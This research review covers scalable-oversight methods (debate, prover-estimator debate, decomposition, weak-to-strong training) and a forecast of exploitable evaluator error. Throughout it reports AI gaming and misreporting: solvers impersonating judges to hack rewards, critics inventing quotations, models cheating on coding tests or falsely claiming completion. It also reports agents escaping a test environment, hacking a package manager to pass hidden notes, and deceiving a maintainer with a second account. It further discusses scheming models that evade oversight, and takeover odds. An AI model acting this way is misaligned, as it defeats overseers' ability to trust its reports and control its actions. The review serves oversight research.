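Elasky and colleagues let their models argue for whatever they believed, and the judge could see the whole problem. They tested five pairs of models, each with a stronger debater and a weaker judge, on programming problems and visual puzzles. In three pairs, debate raised a combined score for recognizing right and wrong answers by 7 to 16 points over consultancy, mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong answers. The other two pairs showed no benefit. Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. Five pairs are too few to show that this holds generally.

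Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. A single critique gave most of the benefit, so the back-and-forth that distinguishes debate from an ordinary AI review added little in these tests.

Debate may help human judges more than AI judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in total. Participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers arranged the groups so that about half the participants began with a false belief about the general topic.

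| Judge and protocol | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, debate, then a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, debate and a weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

The gains from debate for individuals and for groups of people were statistically significant, but the gain on related questions was not. GPT-5.2 also improved significantly, while Claude Sonnet 4's decline could have been due to chance. In discussions among similar judges, those in the minority gave up correct views more often than they corrected wrong ones. More varied groups showed the opposite pattern.

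Debate clearly helped people here, but they still scored less than eight points above chance. GPT-5.2 had scored 85 percent before reading any debate, so people would have done far better by copying its answers. A developer deciding whether to use debate needs to know whether it works better than simply trusting a model.

### When people already know the AI's answer

The two studies in *Confirmation bias* made that comparison. In both, people knew an AI's answer and knew that the AI was usually but not always right.

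In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They could question GPT-3.5, which had been right on three of the four when asked directly. Half also read its arguments for both answers, much like a one-round debate. Accuracy rose from 55 percent to 71 percent after the conversation, but everyone could have scored 75 percent by copying the model's direct answers.

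People who read both arguments scored 73 percent and those who did not scored 69 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The arguments did improve accuracy on questions the model got wrong, but the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance. Offering a bonus for questioning the model well made no significant difference.

The second study gave people more time and access to the web. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers read an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75 percent of the time, and did about 20 minutes of research. Half also received GPT-4's suggestions for checking its answer. Those with suggestions scored 73 percent, and those without scored 74 percent. Both groups became more confident in the AI's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. Experts thought only about 40 percent of the suggestions were likely to help, so better advice might have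 worked.

Another ten people did the research without seeing any AI answer and also averaged 73 percent. Two of them scored 90 and 88 percent, higher than all 106 people in the main study, while another two scored 50 and 58 percent. The group is too small to establish much, but seeing the AI's answer first may have kept some capable people from finding its mistakes.

These results conflict with a more hopeful 2022 experiment, in which Bowman and colleagues found that people working with a model did better than either people or the model alone. *Confirmation bias* reanalyzes their data. On factual questions, people who answered correctly had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. In a replication, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. *Confirmation bias* suggests that people answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the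 model, without getting much better at judging what it told them.

This strategy can work well when people know things the model doesn't. If a model is right 70 percent of the time and a person knows the answer to a random fifth of the questions, the two together score 76 percent (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7). The benefit disappears once the model knows everything the person knows. The reanalysis is only suggestive, since harder questions could cause both longer conversations and more mistakes. The pattern didn't appear on questions about a long text, where people did better with the model's help for some other reason.

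### Training models to debate

Unlike these experiments, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used the judge's verdicts to train the debaters. It comes close to the training experiment that McAleese and colleagues lacked the resources to run.

A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model learned to solve competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each final answer eight times without seeing the correct one. The solver's reward was the share of favorable verdicts. In the debate version, the solver model also played a critic, whose reward was the share of unfavorable verdicts.

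Without the critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to add comments that impersonated the judge or the critic. About 90 percent of its solutions contained these comments by 30 percent of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60 percent of the way through. With the critic, the judge's verdicts remained a good guide to correctness for much longer, and the solver kept its accuracy.

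| Source of the solver's reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| AI judge alone | 72.6% |
| AI judge with a debating critic | 74.7% |
| The correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on correct answers. For hard-to-check work, accuracy that lasts through training matters more than a higher peak, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy starts to fall and training should stop.

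However, this success required limits on the critic. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time, because the judge was biased toward long arguments. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but could also stop a critic from explaining a subtle flaw. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic often invented quotations and the judge believed them. Letting the solver reply brought accuracy nearly back to the level reached with the stronger judge. In similar experiments, Wells and colleagues (2026) found that the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with false complaints. Kenton and colleagues think current models will probably exploit the judge unless developers restrict the debaters.

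The experiment also used problems with definite answers, and everything relevant was in the text. A critic of the research report would need the data files and the record of what the agent did, as well as the report itself.

### Can weaker judges oversee much stronger models?

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how debate outcomes changed with the abilities of judges and debaters. They used Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a 400-point lead gives a player ten-to-one odds of winning. On one set of questions, more capable judges chose the right side more often, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. On another set, neither kind of ability made much difference.

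*Confirmation bias* points out that the questions behind the first result, which looks favorable to judges, did not get harder as the debaters improved. The better judges may have known more of the answers. Extrapolating from their results, Engels and colleagues estimated that oversight by debate would succeed 51.7 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, when the model being overseen is 400 points stronger than the first trusted judge.

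They also calculated when a chain of overseers would help. In such a chain, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Suppose the overseer has odds of 100 to 1 against a model of equal ability, and the odds fall tenfold for every 400 points of the other model's advantage. The overseer then has a 50 percent chance of success against a model 800 points stronger. Adding a model halfway between them raises the chance to 83 percent, because each of the two checks succeeds 91 percent of the time. If the overseer is at a disadvantage even against an equal, extra links lower the chance of success. The calculation treats the checks as independent, although a mistake in one could carry over to the next.

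### Flaws that neither debater can find

A dishonest debater can also win with an argument whose flaw nobody can locate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a very large number, the product of two primes. Computers can quickly establish that the number isn't prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. The dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges, and asserts that each range contains no factor. The honest debater knows that at least one of these assertions is false but can't tell which, so it has to guess which range to challenge. The dishonest debater then divides that range in the same way. Similar arguments appeared without prompting in experiments that Barnes described in 2020.

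In prover-estimator debate, the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw in an argument. The "prover" divides its claim into smaller ones, and its opponent, the "estimator", gives each a probability of being true. The prover must then choose a probability it considers wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If one of ten claims is false and neither side knows which, the estimator can give each a 90 percent chance of being true. The prover can't reliably find an error in these estimates, so it gains almost nothing from the confusing argument.

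Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest prover in this game earns a positive reward on average against any estimator, as long as it can answer every smaller question and its argument is "stable". They also proved that some estimator, with computing power comparable to the prover's, can hold a dishonest prover's average reward close to what it earns from the answers it gets right. The computing power this estimator needs grows quickly with the number of claims at each step, so the prover must divide the problem into only a few claims at a time.

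Stability limits how much small doubts about an argument's parts can affect its conclusion. An argument is *ρ*-stable if the conclusion has at most a *ρε* chance of being wrong whenever each part has at most an *ε* chance of being wrong. Suppose a drug works in two thirds of all studies, and the conclusion is that most studies support it. The paper shows that *ρ* is 4 in this case, so if each study has a 1 percent chance of error, the conclusion has at most a 4 percent chance of being wrong, even if the errors are correlated. For a chain of 20 steps that must all be correct, *ρ* is 20.

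A July 2026 revision corrects an error in the main theorem's original definition of stability. The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are right, so it would help little with work that depends on long, delicate reasoning. It guarantees an honest prover a reward of at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1) for an argument with *d* levels, so the guarantee shrinks as arguments get deeper. When *ρ* is 4 and *d* is 5, it is about 0.0002. The proof also assumes that people answer the final small questions correctly. If a prover could predict even occasional human mistakes on those questions, it might gain more by exploiting them than by being honest.

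### Splitting a task into parts

In decomposition, people judge the parts of a task separately and then combine their judgments. For the research report, they might check whether the agent used the right dataset, whether its code produces the figures in the text, and whether those figures support the conclusion.

Leike and colleagues' recursive reward modeling repeats this at increasing levels of difficulty:

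1. People train helper models on narrow tasks they can judge, such as checking that code produces a reported figure.
2. They use the helpers to judge research reports and train a report-writing model on those judgments.
3. They use the report-writing model to help judge something harder, such as whether 50 studies support a new drug.

Decomposition works if each part is easier to judge than the whole and the effect of mistakes shrinks as they pass upward. Suppose people make a fresh mistake in 4 percent of judgments, each judgment relies on five answers from helpers, and people catch 90 percent of the helpers' wrong answers. If any wrong answer they miss spoils the judgment, the error rate at each level is roughly 4 percent plus half (5 × 0.1) the rate at the level below. It rises from 4 to 6 to 7 percent and levels off near 8. If people catch only 70 percent of wrong answers, it rises from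 4 to 10 to 19 percent and keeps growing. With five answers per judgment, people must catch more than 80 percent of wrong answers for the error rate to level off.

Bowkis and colleagues doubt that decomposition will be reliable enough for safety research, because some of the parts still require difficult judgments. For example, assessing a new model might require judging how much an experiment with a deliberately misaligned model reveals about the new one. Experts could disagree about that even if they knew every detail of the experiment. Bowkis and colleagues accept that decomposition would still help if such questions are easier than the original question, but they don't know whether they are in practice.

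They also object that most protocols assume the answers are easy to combine. They are when a conclusion follows from a list of facts that are all true. But a safety assessment consists mostly of probabilities, and the uncertainties behind them are connected in complicated ways. Several papers may appear unrelated when compared in pairs and still depend on one another as a group. These connections can also change suddenly. If a new model learned to interfere with its own training, every paper that assumed it couldn't would become unreliable at once.

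The stability condition in prover-estimator debate partly addresses this objection, because it limits error no matter how the errors are correlated. But it does so by rejecting conclusions that depend heavily on a few uncertain parts, and a safety assessment might be such a conclusion.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest reducing how much evidence people have to combine. An agent would regularly condense a large body of research into a few new results, and a second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from them. The more accurate the predictions, the higher the first agent would score. People could then examine the few results closely. But this score would also reward an agent for accurately condensing conclusions that are wrong.

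### Specialists who can only rule answers out

Some questions need knowledge from several fields, so no single expert can judge the answer. A cardiologist, for example, may be sure that a patient doesn't have heart disease without knowing what the illness is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure a model's accuracy from such partial judgments.

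Each question has *K* possible answers, and each answer has its own specialist. The researchers pick one specialist at random and ask whether that specialist's answer is the correct one. A "yes" gives them the correct answer. A "no" rules out one option, and they record whether the model avoided it. If the model avoids the excluded option in a fraction *q* of these cases, its estimated accuracy is

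(*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2)

If evaluators rule out one of four options on each question, a model that avoids the excluded option 90 percent of the time has an estimated accuracy of 70 percent (3 × 0.9 − 2). An equally precise estimate would require about 3.9 times as many of these judgments as complete answers. With 20 options and the same accuracy, it would require about 27 times as many.

The method assumes that every specialist is right. With 20 options, if specialists' mistakes change *q* by one percentage point, the estimated accuracy changes by 19 points. Someone must also list the possible answers in advance, which can't be done for most open-ended research. Yin and colleagues improved AI agents' performance by using the estimates to choose between designs. For problems such as difficult diagnoses, the method could keep evaluation possible when questions become too broad for any one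 person, but it doesn't help when no specialist can rule out any of the answers.

### Training on easier tasks

A developer could also avoid scoring the hardest tasks during training. To teach an agent to write research reports, for example, the developer could give it datasets with planted findings, reward it for reporting them correctly, and then ask it to analyze real data.

Reliable checks on the practice tasks would keep training from rewarding faked analysis, but they wouldn't favor a model with the intended goal of analyzing data honestly over one that does so only when someone can check. The two would behave differently only on real work. The method therefore assumes that models tend to learn the more general kind of honesty.

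Weak-to-strong generalization instead uses imperfect scores on the hard tasks themselves. Researchers train a strong model on a weaker model's answers and test whether the student does better than its teacher. Suppose the teacher is right 60 percent of the time and the strong model would reach 90 percent if trained on correct answers. If it reaches 75 percent with the teacher's answers, it has recovered half of the 30-point gap. Burns and colleagues found in 2023 that strong models consistently outperformed their weak teachers but usually didn't close the gap.

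Weak-to-strong generalization can work because a capable model may already know how to do the task and need only a rough indication of what its weaker teacher wants. As with other evaluators, the main danger is the teacher's consistent mistakes, which a strong student can learn to reproduce. The method would therefore stop error from growing only if the student learns the task more easily than it learns those mistakes.

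Developers can also train evaluators on easier problems and use them to supervise harder ones, as Yin and colleagues report that Sun and colleagues did in 2024. This approach assumes that whatever distinguishes good work from bad on easy problems also does so on hard ones.

### The disagreement about transfer

Based on a February 2026 interview, Bowkis and colleagues attribute to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the view that training on an ever wider range of mostly checkable tasks will also make models good at tasks that are hard to check. Models' success at fuzzy tasks such as writing seems to support this. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can reliably recognize good writing, so models probably learned to write well from human feedback and self-criticism on similar tasks, with little need for transfer from checkable tasks.

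Bowkis and colleagues think transfer is especially uncertain for research on whether models are honest. A developer could train a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping that it will learn the seemingly similar skill of designing better ones. But if the existing tests don't really measure honesty, the model may learn only to predict the results of flawed tests. The developer also can't confirm that the skill has transferred without judging the new designs, which nobody can do reliably. Bowkis and colleagues worry less about whether good performance will last once a model is released, partly because developers can keep training it on the work it does in use.

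Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm", while METR found progress on hard-to-score tasks. Neither settles the question, because developers also train directly on open-ended tasks.

Skill and honesty may also transfer differently from easier tasks to harder ones. Developers can train models on plenty of checkable programming tasks, but Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45 percent of the time. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such tasks 29 percent of the time. Both models now have successors, but we can see from these results that a model can become a good programmer without becoming reliably honest about its programs.

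### What would decide between the two views

To separate transfer from direct training, researchers could train one copy of a model only on checkable tasks and another on experts' careful judgments of open-ended work. Both would then attempt research problems that experts had solved but whose solutions neither copy had seen. If the first copy did about as well as the second and kept up as the problems became less like its training, the result would support Amodei's view. If it fell further behind, or did well only where it expected a check, the result would support Bowkis and colleagues. The test would therefore need to include chances to fake results in ways that the model would expect to go unnoticed but the researchers could detect.

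Sandwiching experiments could test debate and decomposition by comparing non-experts who use the protocol with non-experts who accept the model's answer. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest having one team instruct an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team tries to find them with AI assistance. They propose testing whether agents can combine connected evidence by having the agents predict sets of correlated events with known outcomes.

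The most informative experiments would show how the remaining error changes with task difficulty. A protocol that halves error on today's tasks could still fail on later ones if its benefit shrinks as the work gets harder. Researchers can measure this only up to the hardest problems that some expert can reliably judge, and would have to extrapolate beyond them.

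## Combining the estimates into a forecast

Evaluator error next year depends on several changes that happen at once. Developers train on different tasks, evaluators miss a different share of the faults, models may get better at predicting which faults evaluators miss, and AI assistance may catch more of those faults. A forecast has to estimate the size of each change and multiply the estimates.

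### Assembling the inputs

The calculation has five steps:

1. Divide training into types of task and estimate each type's share.
2. For each type, estimate how often the model fails and how often an unaided evaluator would miss the failure.
3. Estimate what share of those oversights the model can predict.
4. Remove the share that AI-assisted oversight catches, preferably measured at the end of training.
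5. Multiply by the reward gained from a successful fake, add up the types, and repeat for a later date.

For each type of task, steps 2 to 4 give the chance of an exploitable error:

chance = failure rate × share the evaluator misses × share the model can predict × share that assistance leaves

In the earlier illustration, the training advantage rose from 0.037 to 0.124. At the later date, hard tasks made up 60 percent of training. The agent failed half of them, the evaluator had blind spots for 80 percent of those failures, the agent recognized all the blind spots, and nobody used AI assistance. The chance on hard tasks was therefore 0.5 × 0.8 × 1 × 1 = 0.4. The table starts from this case and improves one input at a time.

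| Input | Later case | Changed to | Training advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard tasks' share of training | 60% | 30% | 0.067 |
| Failure rate on hard tasks | 50% | 25% | 0.064 |
| Failures the evaluator misses | 80% | 40% | 0.064 |
| Blind spots the model can predict | 100% | 50% | 0.064 |
| Exploitable error that assistance removes | 0% | 50% | 0.064 |
| Reward gained from a fake | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.062 |
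| Chance of exploitable error on easy tasks | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.122 |

Halving the chance of exploitable error on hard tasks, by any of these routes, still leaves the advantage well above 0.037. To get back to 0.037 this way, the chance would have to fall from 0.4 to 0.11. Two halvings would be enough. For example, if the model could predict only half the blind spots and assistance caught half of the remaining fakes, the advantage would be 0.034. Better checks on easy tasks hardly reduce the advantage, because those tasks contribute only 0.004 to it.

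The most important input is the model's ability to predict what its evaluator will miss, because equal cuts to most inputs have about the same effect and this input's true value is the least certain. The advantage would be 0.004 if the model could predict none of the blind spots on hard tasks, and 0.124 if it could predict all of them. Researchers have not measured where current models fall in this range.

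Greenblatt's April 2026 essay for Redwood Research provides more evidence about assistance. He estimated success rates of 80 and 50 percent for his tailored fixes, which would give advantages of 0.028 and 0.064 respectively, the first below the starting value and the second above it.

Developers have the most control over the task mix and the reward for faking. They could halve the gain from faking success by raising the reward for honestly admitting failure from 0.5 to 0.75. But a real success would then earn only 0.25 more than admitting failure, so the agent would have less reason to learn the task.

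Two sets of guesses show how widely the total could vary. In both, the agent fails half of the hard tasks.

| | Favorable | Unfavorable |
|---|---|---|
| Hard tasks' share of training | 40% | 60% |
| Failures the evaluator misses | 60% | 80% |
| Blind spots the model can predict | 30% | 90% |
| Exploitable error that assistance removes | 60% | 20% |
| Training advantage | 0.013 | 0.090 |

The evidence doesn't rule out either column, so the advantage could fall to about a third of its starting value or more than double. The unfavorable direction seems more likely on the hardest work, because reviewers do worse as work gets larger and more complex, and assistance probably loses some of its effect when models train against it. The favorable column also requires models to stay fairly bad at predicting what reviewers will miss, although some already reason about their graders during training.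 A developer could still keep the total low by training mostly on tasks with reliable checks.

### Greenblatt's predictions

Few published forecasts address this kind of error directly. The most specific is in Greenblatt's essay, which predicts what will happen within a year to the overselling, unfinished work and cheating he had seen:

- He gave about a 70 percent chance that the behavior would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer be one of the top few obstacles to using the models.
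- He gave about a 45 percent chance that it would be virtually eliminated.
- He thought similar behavior would very likely persist on tasks that are very hard to check.

The first two figures imply a 25 percent chance of a great reduction without elimination, and a 30 percent chance that neither prediction comes true. Greenblatt was more confident that models would stop quitting early for no good reason than that they would stop overselling. He also expected, less confidently, that subtler versions would remain even on work that isn't especially hard to check.

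Tasks get harder as models improve, so a fair test would push a 2027 model as close to its limits as Greenblatt's projects pushed Opus 4.6, with unsupervised runs as long and work as hard to check. A falling cheating rate on a fixed set of tasks is therefore only weak support. The 70 percent prediction could also come true because some other obstacle became more important, even if models oversold their work as often as before.

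Nobody can score these two predictions until the year ends in April 2027. The low cheating rates of the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models on ordinary tasks are encouraging. In an August interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt*, four months into the period, Greenblatt thought models were improving but were still much more likely than his human colleagues to pretend they had done a task.

He also said that after seeing OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheat blatantly in early 2025, he had expected misbehavior to become rarer and the worst cases to become more serious. He thought this had roughly happened, though he had not expected the spike in several kinds of misbehavior in GPT-5.6 Sol. He was also surprised by how far some agents went in hacking tests. In one run by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent offered malicious code to a real software project, then used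 a second account to assure the maintainer that the code was safe.

Several of Sol's rates fell to almost zero in GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next major model, which fits the expected decline. But Greenblatt stated this expectation after most of the events, and there is no agreed scale for severity, so the expectation deserves less credit than a prediction recorded beforehand.

His prediction about the hardest tasks has no deadline. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff rejected evaluations designed by AI. The rejected designs show that models still do poorly on some hard-to-check work, but this may be because the models lack the ability. To score the prediction, experts would need to find out whether the models had also presented their work misleadingly.

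### Sloppy work, open cheating or scheming

The Redwood Research essay also describes five simplified futures, which can overlap:

- **Slopolis:** Even very capable models do poor work that looks good wherever checking is difficult, perhaps without knowing that it is poor.
- **Hackistan:** Blatant cheating is common and increasingly sophisticated. People can often detect it afterward but can't get rid of it.
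- **Schemeria:** Models often have long-term goals of their own, and developers have clear evidence of this, perhaps from catching them in the act.
- **Lurkville:** Models have such goals but are waiting, and nobody has caught them.
- **Easyland:** Good behavior carries over to new situations, and models aren't scheming.

At the start of 2025, Greenblatt thought Hackistan was the likely direction. By April 2026, he considered Slopolis more likely around the time AI fully automates AI research and development. His median date for full automation has since been around late 2030 or early 2031, so it is much too early to say which future he should have expected.

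Several incidents in the summer of 2026 looked more like Hackistan. OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. According to the interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, other OpenAI agents hacked a software package manager and used it to leave one another secret notes that helped them do well on evaluations. People took about a month to discover this.

The lower rates reported for Astra could mean that developers are moving toward Easyland, but an outside observer would see the same lower rates in Lurkville. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model, but Greenblatt doubts that the measurements justify this claim. He argues that if developers train against the misbehavior they can detect, a model may learn to misbehave only when it won't be caught. He does not show that this happened to Astra, and calls for independent tests to find out.

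One way to rule out Lurkville is to show that models can't scheme without being caught. Readable reasoning helps show this, but Astra may have made it less dependable. Greenblatt noted that Astra appeared to solve hard competition mathematics without writing out any reasoning, though he worried that it had already seen some of the problems. In April, he wrote that he would worry much more about both scheming scenarios if models gained extensive unreadable reasoning or shared memory before they automated AI research. Astra is a step toward that condition, but one jump in ability doesn't show that models have met it.

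The Hugging Face case also provides evidence about evaluators. Greenblatt helped lead an outside investigation, in which investigators had to analyze more than a thousand very long transcripts from agents that had run for days. They relied heavily on AI tools, whose findings were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The agents analyzing the incident were about as capable as those involved in it, so equal ability was not enough to make the analysis reliable.

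### What the AI 2027 team expected models to want

*AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) is a supplement to *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress by the AI Futures Project, a research group. It is about what goals training would give "Agent-3", a fictional model that can do all the work of a human research engineer. Programs and other AI models score almost all of Agent-3's training. Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland gave their own estimates of the chance that each type of goal would feature prominently in its behavior. Several types can be prominent at once, so each person's estimates add up to more than 100 percent.

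| Type of goal | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goals in its written instructions | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| What its developers intended | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| An unintended version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Reward or reinforcement | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Things that went along with reward in training | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Other goals | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| Different goals in different circumstances | 80% | 90% | 80% |

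Reward or reinforcement is the closest match to a fitness-seeker, and the estimates for it differ by a factor of ten. The main argument for it is the same as Mallen's argument for fitness-seekers. Kokotajlo's reasons for doubt are that conflicts between reward and the written rules might be too rare to matter in a limited amount of training, and that a careful team could catch a reward-seeking model with something like Mallen's honest tests.

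Evaluator error could lead a model to pursue an unintended version of its written goals even if the model never seeks reward for itself. Overseers can often tell whether a model finished its task but not whether it was honest about how it did so. Training might then preserve the model's helpfulness but teach it that "always be honest" allows misleading statements that are technically true.

All three forecasters thought it likely that a model's goals would depend on circumstances. For example, a model might ignore its written rules and pursue reinforcement in 95 percent of situations, but obey the rules in the 5 percent where they clearly prohibit something. Such a model would pass any test with an explicit rule and still exploit an evaluator on ambiguous work.

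Nobody can score these estimates yet because no model matches Agent-3. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. He counts this milestone as reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. The AI Futures Project published several more timeline and policy pieces through October 2026 but presented none as a revision of the goals forecast. Even when a suitable model exists, the forecasters will have to decide what counts as featuring "prominently".

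Early evidence from weaker models is mixed. Beliefs about graders have a growing effect on o3's behavior, which supports the estimates for reward. The many separate exploits in Yudelson and Ivanov's models fit better with goals that merely correlated with reward.

*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that Kokotajlo still thinks loss of control is more likely than not if companies keep racing, partly because AI systems' work would become too complex for people to understand. His group's later plan for a slower transition, *AI 2040*, relies on many years with roughly human-level AI. One of its authors acknowledged in a discussion that making AI competent at philosophy, which is very hard to check, might be difficult and might not happen by default.

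### The more hopeful forecasts

In the August interview, Patel pointed out that results on Anthropic's alignment audits had improved overall, though not steadily, as reinforcement learning grew from a negligible part of training to perhaps half. If more training against imperfect scores mainly taught models to cheat, one might expect the results to have worsened. Patel also compared models to teenagers who pretend to know how to do a job that is beyond them, and expected models to pretend less as they became more capable.

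Greenblatt accepted that better audit results are some evidence of improvement, but suspected that models usually recognize the audits as tests. He replied that a well-aligned model would say when it was struggling. More capable models will also be given harder tasks to struggle with.

A commenter on the Redwood Research essay described current models more favorably, saying that they don't strategically cover up their mistakes and usually admit them when asked. Greenblatt's experience supports the second claim. The agent with two accounts is a counterexample to the broader idea that models don't deceive strategically, but the example comes from a hacking test and doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary work.

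*It's really difficult to get AIs to be dishonest or evil* includes a dispute about whether models' false statements count as lies. One participant argued that critics are too quick to call every mistake a lie, and another replied that the falsehoods tend to be self-serving. That tendency matters more for a forecast than whether the falsehoods count as lies, because self-serving mistakes can raise a model's score.

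The AI safety researcher David Dalrymple, known as davidad, has become much more optimistic. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* (2026), he estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 percent. He hopes that aligned models will recognize shared ideas of what is good, cooperate in defending them, and resist training that rewards gaming a verifier. If he is right, evaluator error could grow without changing models much, because they would never try to exploit it. A developer could test this by checking whether a capable model keeps declining to use an exploit it knows about while training continues to reward using it.

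Greenblatt, by comparison, gave a 35 to 40 percent chance that AI will take over by 2040. The two probabilities are for different events, and both depend on much more than evaluator error, so we can't use observations from 2026 to score them.

### How soon harder tasks will arrive

Forecasts of ability can be checked sooner, and they affect how quickly developers can move training to harder work. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best time horizon on METR's software tasks would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a middle range of 15 to 40 hours. By March she considered this much too conservative. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported a figure of up to 27 hours, which is within her original range. But it comes from newer, harder tasks, so it doesn't show that her January forecast was right.

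Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* made the bolder prediction that by the end of 2026, models would succeed half the time on software tasks that would take a person years or even decades, if the tasks were easy to check and needed few new ideas. It predicted 90 percent reliability only on tasks that would take a person hours or days. METR's tasks don't meet the same conditions, so its 27-hour figure can't confirm or refute this prediction either.

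Even predictions with apparently clear outcomes can be hard to score. Cotra also predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she wrote that she first thought this prediction had clearly failed, but found the case more ambiguous when she looked into it.

### Indicators to track

The source of a test can matter more than the score, because some measurements would look much the same whether models had become honest or had learned to avoid getting caught. As an invented example, suppose a forecaster thinks the two are equally likely. On tests its developer trained against, an honest model has a 95 percent chance of a near-zero cheating rate, and a model that hides its cheating has an 80 percent chance. Seeing a near-zero rate should raise the forecaster's confidence in honesty only from 50 to 54 percent.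 If unfamiliar tests by outsiders would give good results for 90 percent of honest models and 30 percent of the others, a good result on those tests alone should raise it from 50 to 75 percent.

| Indicator | Raises the forecast of exploitable error | Lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Experts regrade work at the limit of the newest models' ability | Ordinary evaluators miss a growing share of faults | They miss a steady or falling share |
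| Models try to pick which of two flaws an evaluator missed | Accuracy climbs well above half | Accuracy stays near half |
| A critic's catch rate from the start to the end of training | It falls below half | It stays at three quarters or more |
| How developers score open-ended tasks | They use more rubrics and customer reactions without more expert checks | They turn the work into tasks with reliable checks |
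| Developers' cheating tests compared with outsiders' | Outsiders find much more cheating | The rates agree on unfamiliar, difficult tasks |
| How people discover serious incidents | By accident, or after weeks | Through routine monitoring, within hours |
| What models can do without written reasoning | They solve much harder problems | Difficult work still requires readable reasoning |

The three-quarters threshold for critics comes from the illustrative case, where assistance had to remove nearly that much error to restore the original training advantage. The threshold would be higher if hard tasks grew to 80 percent of training and lower if models could predict only some of the blind spots.

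The first three indicators would be the most informative, but developers hold most of the data for them. Outsiders can already follow incidents and cheating tests. Greenblatt recommends judging reward-seeking by tests at the limit of what models can do. The growth rate of time horizons shows how fast that limit is moving. The length of the horizons is a poorer guide, since ErnestScribbler found that counting failed human attempts would raise it by 28 to 47 percent.

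Researchers could test Greenblatt's forecast at its April 2027 deadline by giving the newest models two sets of projects at the limit of the models' ability, one that experts can check with some effort and one on which experts often disagree. If overselling has largely disappeared from the first set but not the second, the result will support his forecast, and estimates for hard-to-check training should rise. If outside experts find little overselling in either set, even where the models had no reason to expect a check, those estimates should fall considerably.
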